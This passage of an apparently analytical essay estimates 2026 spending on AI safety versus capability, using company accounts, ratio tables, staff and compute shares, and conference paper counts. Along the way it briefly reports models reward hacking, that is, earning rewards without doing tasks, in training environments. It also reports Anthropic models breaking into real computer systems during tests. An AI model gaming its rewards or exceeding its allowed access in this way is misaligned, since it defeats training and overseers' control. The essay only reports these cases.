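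The accounts also give a rough ceiling on the cost per person. The Indian Express reports an operating loss of $693 million on $16.3 billion of revenue for the first half of 2026, so costs were about $17 billion. Compute accounted for $8.95 billion of this, and partner fees and marketing for about $3.1 billion, based on the margins Tom's Hardware calculated. The remaining $4.9 billion or so covered pay and all other costs. Doubling that for a full year and dividing by 5,300 people gives a ceiling of about $1.9 million per person, compared with the central estimate of $1 million.

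Compute may cost more than staff. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's compute spending in the half-year went on training, research and internal use, against $2.38 billion for serving customers. Doubling these figures gives about $11.9 billion and $4.8 billion for the year, which are probably too low because Anthropic is growing fast. The staff and compute shares in the table are assumptions, and nobody outside the company has the information to replace them.

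| Anthropic, 2026 | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff on narrow safety research | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Staff on evaluations, safeguards and monitoring | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Staff on security | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Cost per head | $0.35 million | $1 million | $1.9 million |
| Share of research compute, narrow | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| Share of research compute, middle | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| Share of serving compute, middle only | 1% | 3% | 5% |
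| Narrow total | $100 million | $500 million | $1,600 million |
| Middle total | $260 million | $1,030 million | $3,200 million |

In the central case, 5 per cent of 5,300 people is 265 researchers, who cost $1 million each, or $265 million. Adding 2 per cent of the research compute, or $237 million, gives a narrow total of about $500 million. The middle total is about $1 billion, made up of $530 million for 530 people, $356 million for the research compute they use, and $143 million for running safeguards on customers' traffic. This is about 3 per cent of Anthropic's yearly costs, which does not seem unreasonable for a company that presents itself as putting safety first, although 1 per cent or 8 per cent would not seem unreasonable either.

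Each percentage point of the company's research compute that safety researchers use adds about $119 million to the estimate of safety spending, more than the yearly budget of the UK AI Security Institute. An outsider can't tell whether they use 1 per cent or 5 per cent, so the uncertainty about this one company is about $476 million, more than all the government spending in the table of published figures.

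Spending by the other Western companies is also a guess. Scaling up Anthropic's figure by company size would probably overestimate their spending, because they emphasize safety less. The totals here are Anthropic's figure multiplied by 1.5, 2 or 3 to cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the rest. In the low case, the others together spend half as much as Anthropic, and in the high case twice as much.

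### China

ChinaTalk says that independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money". China has 539 billionaires with a combined $2.2 trillion, according to Forbes, but Chinese charities received only about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Most of the Chinese money goes to established causes such as health and education. Companies gave 77 per cent of the Chinese total, while individuals gave 67 per cent of the American total. Individual fortunes built the Western safety nonprofits.

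Chinese law also prevents Western donors from simply filling the gap, however much money they have. Under the 2016 Charity Law, charities must register, disclose their finances and work under the leadership of the Communist Party. A second law from the same year requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or go through an approved Chinese partner, and public security authorities oversee the system. ChinaTalk cites research by Shawn Shieh of the British charity ODI, who found that many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80 to 90 per cent of their funding from abroad to getting the same share at home.

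The podcast host Nathan Labenz also reports in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of his visit, that China has no counterpart to the American safety nonprofits. He sees this as the deepest structural difference between the two countries, because nearly the whole Western safety field grew out of a few people persuading a rich patron to back an unpopular idea.

Most of the work in China therefore depends on the state, universities and companies, including some that sell AI safety services. The main state-backed institutions don't work only on safety. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for about one in ten papers in a database of Chinese frontier safety research kept by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. But it also builds its own family of models, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trains models too. China's counterpart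 to the Western safety institutes, launched in February 2025, is a network of people employed by other institutions and has no budget or staff of its own.

None of these bodies reports safety spending separately, much the same problem as with Anthropic. An allowance of $20 million, $100 million or $400 million under the middle boundary, and a quarter of each under the narrow one, is little more than a guess, though zero would certainly be wrong. China may do a good deal of safety work in state laboratories and universities, where staff cost much less than at Anthropic, so a comparison in dollars could understate how much work it does.

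### The total

The most common error in such totals is to leave out unpublished spending, which counts it as zero. Leaving out the Western companies would reduce the central middle total from $2,900 million to $840 million and make any ratio of capability to safety spending based on it about 3.5 times too high. Those companies also account for almost nine tenths of the gap between the low and high middle totals. One audited figure from each of three or four of them would improve the estimate more than any amount of further work on grants.

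The low and high totals are unlikely extremes, because each assumes that every uncertain item is off in the same direction. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars for 2026. The last row shows how much of the middle totals goes to security staff at Western companies.

| Who pays | Narrow, low | Narrow, central | Narrow, high | Middle, low | Middle, central | Middle, high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
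| Philanthropy | 190 | 350 | 790 | 370 | 590 | 1,050 |
| Governments outside China | 20 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 300 |
| Companies outside China | 150 | 1,000 | 4,800 | 390 | 2,060 | 9,600 |
| China, all sources | 5 | 25 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 365 | 1,425 | 5,790 | 880 | 2,900 | 11,350 |
| Company security staff, included above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 210 | 1,200 |

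## Adding up the money spent on capability and working out the ratio

Much of what companies spend on AI isn't capability spending. Compute bills cover answering customers' questions as well as research, and total costs include advertising. Four totals could serve as the capability side of the ratio: the capital expenditure of the technology industry, the total costs of the frontier AI companies, their research and development (R&D), and their R&D without compute. The estimates here are for 2026, to match the safety totals.

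### Capital expenditure

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Much of the capital expenditure on AI comes from the largest technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years, according to the Axios article *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026). That averages $1.4 trillion a year, but the first year would be below the average because spending is growing. Assuming spending grows 35 per cent a year, the first year comes to about $700 billion, the figure used here. Growth of 50 per cent would give about $530 billion, and 20 per cent about $940 billion. Epoch AI also puts annual capital expenditure on AI computing in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

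Most of the $700 billion has little to do with frontier research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined. OpenAI and its main rivals together don't use most of the world's supply. Counting the whole sum as capability spending therefore includes chips that run other companies' products.

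### Total costs of the frontier AI companies

Anthropic's costs, measured as revenue plus the operating loss, were about $17 billion in the first half of 2026, or $34 billion a year if they stay level. Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* also gives an "adjusted" operating income of $1.6 billion for the same six months, which would put costs at only $14.7 billion, but the unadjusted operating loss is the better figure to use. The net loss is even less suitable, because about $72 billion of the $80.7 billion reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* came from changes in the paper value of convertible notes and other financing, rather than from spending on chips or salaries.

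OpenAI's audited figures for 2025 show costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, the writer Ed Zitron reported the figures and the Financial Times verified them. Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies it spent about $17 billion on compute in 2025 and about $17 billion on everything else. If those other costs don't grow, OpenAI will spend about $67 billion in 2026.

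OpenAI and Anthropic together spend about $101 billion. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI teams and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) don't publish comparable accounts. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had far more compute than Anthropic in 2025 and that SpaceXAI was probably fifth, but this doesn't narrow down the three companies' spending much. Assuming that these three spend as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, the total is about $200 billion. This estimate could easily be wrong by $50 billion either way.

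Anthropic's costs show how much of such a total isn't capability spending. The compute figures in the table are from Tom's Hardware, and the last row is the remainder.

| What Anthropic paid for, first half of 2026 | Amount | Share of costs | Capability spending? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 14% | No |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.64 billion | 4% | No |
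| Partner fees and marketing | About $3.1 billion | 18% | No |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | $5.93 billion | 35% | Mostly |
| Pay and everything else | About $4.9 billion | 29% | Partly |

More than a third of the costs clearly went on something other than capability. "Internal use" is also ambiguous, since an engineer who uses Claude to write training code is doing capability work, but a lawyer who uses it to check a contract isn't.

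### Research and development

R&D spending comes closest to the definition of capability spending, and compute is the largest part of it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models where extra compute for safety should come from. It reports that at least 73 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. In Anthropic's accounts, serving customers cost $2.38 billion of the $8.95 billion spent on compute and infrastructure, or 26.6 per cent, which leaves 73.4 per cent for other uses.

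Gan says "at least" because the accounts give only an upper limit on the compute that paying customers used. The 73 per cent includes free users and internal use, as Gan points out, and some safety work, so it isn't the share that went to capability research. Subtracting the most that free access could have cost, $640 million, leaves 66 per cent. For 2025, the figure equivalent to the 73 per cent was 62 per cent, so the share outside paying customers rose while revenue grew very fast.

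The prospectus also provides a check on outsiders' earlier estimates. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to R&D and $2.7 billion to running its models for customers. Asianet Newsable, citing the Wall Street Journal's reading of the draft prospectus, puts the total at $7.3 billion. Epoch AI's total was about 7 per cent too low, and its R&D share of 60 per cent was close to Gan's 62. That accuracy is good for an estimate based on leaks, and it is a reason to take Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI fairly seriously.

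Epoch AI broke down the costs of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, in the same way, using the documents they published when they sold shares in January 2026. R&D compute was 45 per cent of MiniMax's costs in the first nine months of 2025 and 59 per cent of Z.ai's in the first half, compared with 42 per cent of Anthropic's over the year. Serving customers took 12 per cent of costs at MiniMax and 3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 28 per cent at Anthropic. MiniMax and Z.ai had revenues of only $53 million and $27 million in those periods, so they had few customers to serve. An estimate that applies one company's R&D share to another can therefore be badly wrong if one of them sells much more.

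"Training cost" is a worse guide than R&D spending, because people often use it to mean only the last training run before a release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of released models. Counting only final runs would leave out the other 90% or so, which paid for experiments, making synthetic data, basic research and other work.

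Accounting rules can also change the year in which a cost is counted. The press reports behind Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years". On that basis, training and research compute come to $4 billion, not $5 billion, and spreading the cost of research compute may explain the difference.

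Anthropic's estimated R&D compute for 2026 is $11.9 billion. OpenAI put about half of its compute spending into R&D in 2025, according to the estimates Gan collects, and the same share of its $50 billion for 2026 would be $25 billion. The two companies' total is then about $37 billion, and the total for all five is $74 billion, again assuming that the other three together spend as much as these two.

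The fourth total is R&D spending on staff and everything else except compute. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes this amount. If half of Anthropic's pay and other costs and half of OpenAI's non-compute costs go to research, Anthropic spends $4.9 billion and OpenAI spends $8.7 billion. Doubling their sum, as before, gives about $27 billion for the five companies. Adding the $74 billion spent on compute brings total R&D spending to about $100 billion.

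### Renting and buying the same chips

Adding these totals together would count the same chips twice. OpenAI rents its compute, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Cape Fear Advisors says close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. Microsoft pays for the data centres through its capital expenditure and earns the money back from OpenAI's payments.

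Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips that last five years and rents them to an AI company for $2.5 billion a year. The AI company pays its safety staff $50 million a year.

| What the estimator counts as capability spending | First-year amount | Ratio to safety pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase and rent | $12.5 billion | 250 to 1 |
| Purchase only | $10 billion | 200 to 1 |
| Rent only | $2.5 billion | 50 to 1 |
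| One fifth of the purchase | $2 billion | 40 to 1 |

The first row counts the chips twice. The second avoids this but compares five years of chips with one year of salaries. Either of the last two rows works, and they differ by the cloud company's other costs and its profit. Rent is usually the better choice because it appears in the AI company's own accounts for the same year as its salaries.

The $700 billion of capital expenditure needs the same correction. Spread over a five-year life, this year's purchases add $140 billion to the 2026 total, which should also include a fifth of what companies bought in each of the previous four years. If purchases had grown by 35 per cent a year throughout, the total would be about $420 billion. Buildings last longer than chips, which would lower the total somewhat.

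Spending can also be counted twice when one AI company rents chips from another. SpaceXAI now rents chips to Anthropic, and Tom's Hardware reports that the bill will be about $3.1 billion a month once everything has been delivered, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, more than Anthropic's total costs in the estimate for 2026. A total for 2027 that adds the two companies' spending without subtracting the rent would be far too high.

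Anthropic's future contracts also don't belong in a ratio for 2026, because they cover payments over many years, mostly for compute it hasn't received. Press totals for these commitments range from $417 billion in Outlook Business to roughly $800 billion in Tom's Hardware, with Asianet Newsable reporting more than $600 billion from the draft prospectus. The totals differ because they include different contracts. Anthropic also warns on the cover of the prospectus that its contents are incomplete and may change.

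### The grid of ratios

The table shows each capability total divided by the low, central and high safety totals, rounded to give dollars of capability spending per dollar of safety spending. The narrow safety totals are $365 million (low), $1,425 million (central) and $5,790 million (high), and the middle ones are $880 million, $2,900 million and $11,350 million.

| Capability total, 2026 | Narrow, low | Narrow, central | Narrow, high | Middle, low | Middle, central | Middle, high |
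| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital expenditure on AI, $700 billion | 1,900 | 490 | 120 | 800 | 240 | 62 |
| All costs of frontier AI companies, $200 billion | 550 | 140 | 35 | 230 | 69 | 18 |
| Their R&D, $100 billion | 270 | 70 | 17 | 110 | 34 | 9 |
| Their R&D without compute, $27 billion | 74 | 19 | 5 | 31 | 9 | 2 |

The choice of capability total changes the ratio most, by a factor of about 26 between the highest and lowest totals. Uncertainty in the safety total changes it by a factor of 13 to 16, and the boundary between narrow and middle changes it by a factor of about two in the central case.

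The top and bottom rows are poor candidates. Capital expenditure, in the top row, mixes years and mostly goes to chips for other purposes. The bottom row leaves compute out of capability R&D, while the safety totals include it. Choosing between the two middle rows changes the ratio by only a factor of two, so the biggest problem by far is not knowing what companies spend on safety.

R&D is the best of the four, so the central ratios are about 70 to 1 for narrow safety and 34 to 1 for middle safety. These ratios count the whole R&D budget as capability spending. Subtracting the companies' safety work would lower the R&D total by about 2 per cent using the central estimate for middle safety, and by almost 10 per cent using the high estimate. How dual-purpose work is classified matters more. If 5 per cent of R&D goes on training models to follow instructions, counting that $5 billion as safety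 spending instead would lower the middle ratio to about 12 to 1.

The totals in the grid also cover different organisations. The safety totals include money from philanthropists, governments and China, while the R&D total covers only five American and British-American developers. Counting only the companies outside China on both sides gives (100 − 2.06)/2.06, or about 48 to 1, for the middle boundary, and 99 to 1 for the narrow one. These are the closest to a true spending ratio because both sums come from nearly the same organisations.

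Both depend on the assumption that the other companies combined spend only as much on safety as Anthropic does. Anthropic spends an estimated $16.8 billion on R&D, and the central estimate of its safety spending is $1.03 billion, or about 6 per cent of that. If every frontier company spent the same share on safety, their combined safety spending would be about $6.1 billion and their ratio of capability to safety spending would be about 15 to 1. Whether the industry's ratio is nearer 15 or 50 therefore depends largely on how much OpenAI, Google and Meta spend on safety.

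Anthropic has released one figure that can be used to check the estimate of its spending. About 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety work in a sample week in July, Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Soni, Anthropic considers the figure conservative because it counted compute as capability when it helped safety and capability equally. However, Gan notes that the figure relies on best-effort labels for a single week.

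The central total was based on 3 per cent, and the high total on 8 per cent. Using 6 per cent for Anthropic alone adds about $356 million to the central total and lowers the ratio from 34:1 to about 31:1. The central safety estimate was therefore probably a little low, though this correction is small compared with the uncertainty about everyone else.

### 100 to 1 and 250 to 1

The oldest published ratio is in a 2017 comment on the forum question *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend on*. The commenter says there is "something like 100 times as much funding" for AI research as for AI safety research, and that it would be weird to put only 1 per cent of the effort into making sure a project does what it should. The 1 per cent restates the 100 to 1 ratio, so it is not separate evidence. The comment gives no dollar amounts or source, so the ratio cannot be recomputed.

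The same page quotes Stuart Russell's remark about building bridges right next to the commenter's ratio, and a hurried reader could easily think the ratio was Russell's. There is no sign that the 2,000-to-1 figure came from this page, but the page shows how a spending ratio could be attributed to Russell without his having stated one.

Tom Barnes, a researcher at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, put the ratio of capability to safety spending at 250 to 1 in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Tom Barnes on How to Build a Resilient World* (September 2024). He said the ratio came from trends in philanthropy and private investment in AI through 2023, with about $100 million for safety. Multiplying that by 250 gives about $25 billion for capability.

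The arithmetic is correct, but the two inputs measure different things. Private investment is money that investors put into companies, which may spend it years later and partly on sales or serving customers. It excludes what Google and Meta spend on AI from their own profits. Philanthropy excludes the safety teams inside companies. If those teams had cost another $100 million in 2023, to pick an illustrative figure, the ratio would have been 125 to 1. If the big companies had also spent another $25 billion of their own on capability, the ratio would have returned to 250 to 1. Barnes's ratio may be nearly right for 2023, but only if his omissions roughly cancel out.

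### What would give 2,000 to 1

For capability spending to be 2,000 times safety spending, safety spending would have to be $50 million if capability is measured by the R&D total of $100 billion. That is less than the yearly budget of the UK AI Security Institute alone. Safety spending would have to be $100 million if capability is measured by all the costs of the frontier AI companies, and $350 million if it is measured by capital expenditure.

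Working the other way, each safety total needs a certain amount of capability spending:

| Safety total | Capability spending needed for 2,000 to 1 |
| --- | --- |
| $100 million, a forum estimate for 2024 | $200 billion |
| $133 million, quoted by Tristan Harris | $266 billion |
| $155 million, quoted by Tristan Harris | $310 billion |
| $365 million, narrow low total for 2026 | $730 billion |
| $2,900 million, middle central total for 2026 | $5,800 billion |

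The estimate in the first row comes from *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post that puts global safety spending in 2024 at just over $100 million. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. The gap in the title is between actual safety spending and what the post thinks it should be, so it isn't a ratio of capability to safety.)

If Russell's figure dates from about the spring of 2024, the $200 billion must cover much more than spending by frontier AI companies, which was far lower then. OpenAI's compute cost about $6.8 billion in all of 2024, if Epoch AI's R&D estimate and the reported cost of serving customers are right. The most likely source of the $200 billion is the capital expenditure of large technology companies. The ratio is therefore probably a year of that expenditure divided by donations to safety organisations, though this is a guess.

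For 2026, the same method gives about 1,900 to 1, dividing capital expenditure by the low estimate of safety spending under the narrow definition. A ratio this high requires the widest capability total, the narrowest definition of safety and the lowest estimate of what companies spend on it. A figure of 2,000 to 1 for R&D at AI companies either leaves out the companies' own safety teams or is a mistake.

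One such mistake is comparing several years of capability spending with one year of safety spending. Dividing Goldman Sachs's five-year forecast of $7 trillion by the central middle safety total for one year gives about 2,400 to 1. Using the forecast's yearly average instead gives about 480 to 1. Harris can't have made this error with that forecast, because Axios published it in June 2026, after his interviews.

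### Whether the ratio has risen

The published ratios of 100 to 1 in 2017, 250 to 1 for 2023 and 2,000 to 1 for about 2024 can't establish a trend, because each covers a different set of organisations and at least two were published without their inputs. Switching from Barnes's method to the one Russell is guessed to have used would raise the ratio eightfold even if spending stayed the same.

A better approach is to follow the same organisations over time. Only OpenAI and Coefficient Giving have several years of figures, and they are on opposite sides of the ratio. OpenAI's figures cover its compute spending, and Coefficient Giving's cover the AI safety grants it has committed to.

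| Year | OpenAI's compute | Coefficient Giving's commitments | First divided by second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | About $6.8 billion | $168 million | 40 |
| 2025 | About $17 billion | $351 million | 48 |
| 2026 | About $50 billion | About $1 billion | 50 |

The last column compares growth rates and is not a spending ratio. OpenAI's compute bill grew about sevenfold in two years and the largest safety donor's commitments about sixfold, so philanthropy has nearly kept up, which is rather surprising given the published ratios. Since grants take years to spend, the money that safety groups can use may lag behind those commitments.

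Only part of the growth in OpenAI's compute spending is growth in capability spending. On the estimates Gan collects, R&D fell from about three quarters of the company's compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. R&D compute spending therefore rose only from about $5 billion to $8.3 billion, while the total grew two and a half times. At Anthropic, the share of compute not used to serve paying customers rose. A ratio based on total costs can go up in a year when one based on R&D goes down.

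Company safety budgets would show how the ratio is changing, but there is no series of figures for them. Anthropic's compute spending for training, research and internal use grew nearly fivefold, from at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion a year later. Its safety spending may have grown about as fast, which would have kept its ratio level, but there is no earlier figure to compare with the 6 per cent for July 2026. Anthropic says it will publish these measures regularly, so by next year it should be possible to tell whether the safety share of its research compute is rising.

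The share of compute spending that goes to research will matter more as payments on the contracts begin. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered, nearly six times its annualized compute spending in the first half of 2026. If most of that goes to research, safety spending will have to grow nearly sixfold to keep the ratio the same.

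## Counting staff, computing power and papers instead of money

Frontier AI companies don't publish their safety budgets, so outsiders often count something easier to see, such as staff, compute or research papers. Safety's percentage share of any of these is not its share of spending, and the percentages can differ a lot even within one company.

### Staff

The leading companies declined to give figures for their safety staff, so Parmy Olson (2026) turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety work. According to the version of the column in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, it found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which together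 had more than 11,000 employees. Safety staff were therefore at most 3.4 per cent of the total.

Anthropic had 119 of the 373, which leaves 254 for the other three companies combined. Few of those are likely to be at xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

Glass.ai's definition is close to the broad boundary. It covers alignment researchers, people who keep AI tools secure, and people who try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. The firm also searched generously, including people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay people to report flaws). Bug bounty participants are usually outsiders, so they may be counted in the 373 but not in the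 11,000. Including them is also hard to reconcile with the column's description of all 373 as working full time.

On the other hand, a search of public sources misses people, as Olson acknowledges. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number, and xAI didn't reply. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of its staff whose day job is reducing the risks of advanced AI.

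A company with a small safety team could make the same claim, but some evidence supports Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a freeze of about a month, in April, on changes to the company's reinforcement learning environments (the tasks on which it trains models by rewarding success). Anthropic asked the staff responsible for each environment to test and repair it. More than 10 per cent of the environments had problems, including reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. Presumably few of the people who fixed them have "safety" in their job titles. Some of the work was dual-purpose, because Anthropic would have wanted to repair broken tasks anyway.

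A count of full-time safety staff can miss a lot of the safety work done by other employees. If a company has 30 full-time safety researchers and 200 engineers who each spend 15 per cent of their time on safety, the engineers' time is equivalent to another 30 full-time workers, so a search of job titles would find only half of the safety work.

Anthropic also temporarily reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, as part of a company-wide effort to strengthen defences that its security team began in early April. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The effort began before Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had got into real computer systems during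 tests, so it wasn't a response to those break-ins.

None of the 150 engineers count under the narrow boundary. Those who worked on security count under the middle one, on the separate security line, and those who worked on reliability or privacy count only under the broad one. Anthropic doesn't say how many worked on each, so the middle boundary could include a few of them or nearly all. The researchers who moved to safeguards count under the middle boundary, but Anthropic doesn't say how many there were.

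The estimate also depends on how long the transfer lasted. If the engineers stayed for three months, they contributed 37.5 person-years, which would cost about $37.5 million at $1 million per person per year. Counting them for the whole year would give $150 million. A LinkedIn search would probably have missed all 150 of them, because few people update their profile for a three-month loan, yet they outnumbered the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had found in March.

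Counts that use a stricter definition give far smaller numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) and that only about 16 remained by that August (Fortune, 2024). He described people giving up one by one as the company turned towards products. Kokotajlo knew the teams from the inside but was also a critic of the company, and departures don't show how many replacements OpenAI hired later. Most of the difference between his figure of 16 and a 2026 figure from Glass.ai would come from their different definitions.

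The percentage of staff working on safety also depends on who else the company employs. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs grew from 17 to 31 per cent of open roles at Anthropic over about a year, and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. Openings are a rough guide to staff, since one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, including 400 researchers, 50 of whom work on safety. Safety staff are 5 per cent of the company and 12.5 per cent of its researchers. If it then hires 500 salespeople, safety staff fall to 3.3 per cent of the company but remain 12.5 per cent of its researchers. The number of researchers is the better denominator for a comparison with capability work, but Glass.ai's total covers all employees.

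Even an accurate head count is a poor measure of what the people achieve. Olson points out that one person was the main author of the "constitution" that sets out how Anthropic's Claude should behave, which she takes as a sign of low investment. But she also notes that a core team of roughly a dozen, out of a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the Google DeepMind work on protein folding that won a Nobel Prize.

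### Compute

In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured up to then. The press often shortens this to 20 per cent of OpenAI's compute, which would have been a much larger promise because the company was about to acquire much more.

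OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both leaders resigned. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised compute. They said OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the team's total compute budget never came close to 20 per cent. Tech Brew later relayed a New Yorker report that put the team's share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

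Even 1 to 2 per cent is ambiguous, because chips differ in age. If a new chip does three times as much work as an old one, a team with 2 per cent of the chips has only about 0.7 per cent of the computing power when its chips are all old and the rest are new.

OpenAI's promise was also unclear. Quartz reported that one person told Fortune the company never settled whether the team would get 20 per cent or 5 per cent a year for four years. ConductAtlas, a site that comments on company policies, notes that OpenAI's document didn't define how to measure the compute or how anyone could verify the promise.

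On either reading, the promised amount becomes a smaller share of the total as the total grows. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year when it made the pledge, and its supply then multiplied by 2.5 each year, about as fast as its compute spending grew from 2024 to 2025.

| Years after the pledge | Total compute | Share if the team gets 20 units a year | Share if it gets 5 units a year |
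| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 250 | 8% | 2% |
| 2 | 625 | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 1,563 | 1.3% | 0.3% |

If the promised share is *s* and total compute multiplies by *g* each year, the share after *t* years is *s*/*g*ᵗ. With this growth, OpenAI could have kept the more generous version of its promise and still have been using little more than 1 per cent of its compute on the problem after three years. A promised share of each year's compute wouldn't shrink this way.

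The table also makes it harder to conclude that OpenAI broke its promise. If the team was due only 5 units a year, a share of 2 per cent after one year would have been exactly the amount promised. But that reading doesn't fit well with the sources' account of repeated refusals, and nobody who heard "20 per cent" in 2023 would have expected it. Fortune's sources were anonymous and may have been close to people with a grievance, but there were several of them, and the New Yorker's figure supports their account. OpenAI probably didn't deliver what it had promised, but its wording was too loose for outsiders to calculate the shortfall.

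Disclosure has improved only at Anthropic, whose figure of about 6 per cent of research compute covers one week in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute sent companies a survey in 2026, and five of the nine it grades replied. Its list of 37 indicators includes technical safety research and support for outside researchers but has no entry for the share of staff or compute that goes to safety. (Stuart Russell is one of the seven reviewers who award the grades.)

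Asked in the survey about its plans for keeping advanced AI under control, OpenAI listed its published research and the money its foundation will give away. In March 2026 the foundation committed to invest at least $1 billion of its $25 billion pledge within twelve months, but outsiders can't tell from this how much of its own compute OpenAI gives its safety researchers.

Measures of safety's share of compute also miss some of the compute used as a precaution. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model showed signs of reward hacking, and resumed from an earlier version. An ordinary compute record would probably list both the discarded training and its replacement as capability work. Some of the repeated training arguably counts as safety work, although preventing a model from cheating on its tasks also makes it a better product.

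### Papers

Papers are the easiest of the three to count because they are published. The conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, where much of the field presents its work, accepted 55,794 main-conference papers from 2019 to 2026. One count used a language model to sort all of them by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety (frontier risks and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The safety class contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent of the total.

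Safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of conference papers in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3 per cent in 2026 (999 papers). The 2026 figures cover only the first two conferences of the year and don't yet include NeurIPS.

The definition of safety work affects paper counts as much as it affects spending estimates. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the safety papers and alignment training for 457, and both areas contain a lot of dual-purpose work. Excluding both areas lowers the overall safety share from 4.2 to 2.2 per cent. Excluding them entirely is too strict, since many of those papers are about preventing dangerous behaviour, but it is often hard to tell from an abstract what a method is for.

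Paper counts are a poor guide to spending because some areas produce far more papers per dollar than others. Only nine of the 2,328 papers concern the control of untrustworthy AI systems, yet Redwood Research's grants for such work exceed $70 million. A count of conference papers also leaves out reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

The rise since 2019 does not show that companies or donors have shifted their budgets, either. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had a confirmed link to a safety organisation, programme or funder on the list used for the count, compared with five of nine from 2019. The search misses some links, but most of the growth seems to come from researchers outside the established safety field. Their work may be useful, and much of it probably costs little compared with a frontier company's research.

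Comparing companies by their papers is harder still. Google DeepMind's staff appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. This order is nearly the reverse of the companies' reputations. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) summarises the common belief as Anthropic first, then Google DeepMind and OpenAI about level, with Meta, Mistral and xAI further down and the Chinese developers last. Where each company publishes may explain part of the difference. Anthropic, for example, described its experiment with deliberately flawed training environments on its own Alignment Science blog.

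Dividing a company's safety papers by all its papers removes the effect of size, but the result depends on what the company chooses to publish. Suppose a company runs 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects. It publishes 8 of the safety projects, because they make it look responsible, and only 12 of the capability projects, because the rest would help its rivals. Safety is then 40 per cent of its publications but 10 per cent of its projects. A company could therefore raise its safety share just by publishing less about capability. Olson reports that AI companies typically refuse to share details of how they develop their models, and that a Stanford study found them becoming less transparent. A cross-post of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* accepts that the measurement may have little connection with what people really want to know.

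### Comparing the percentages

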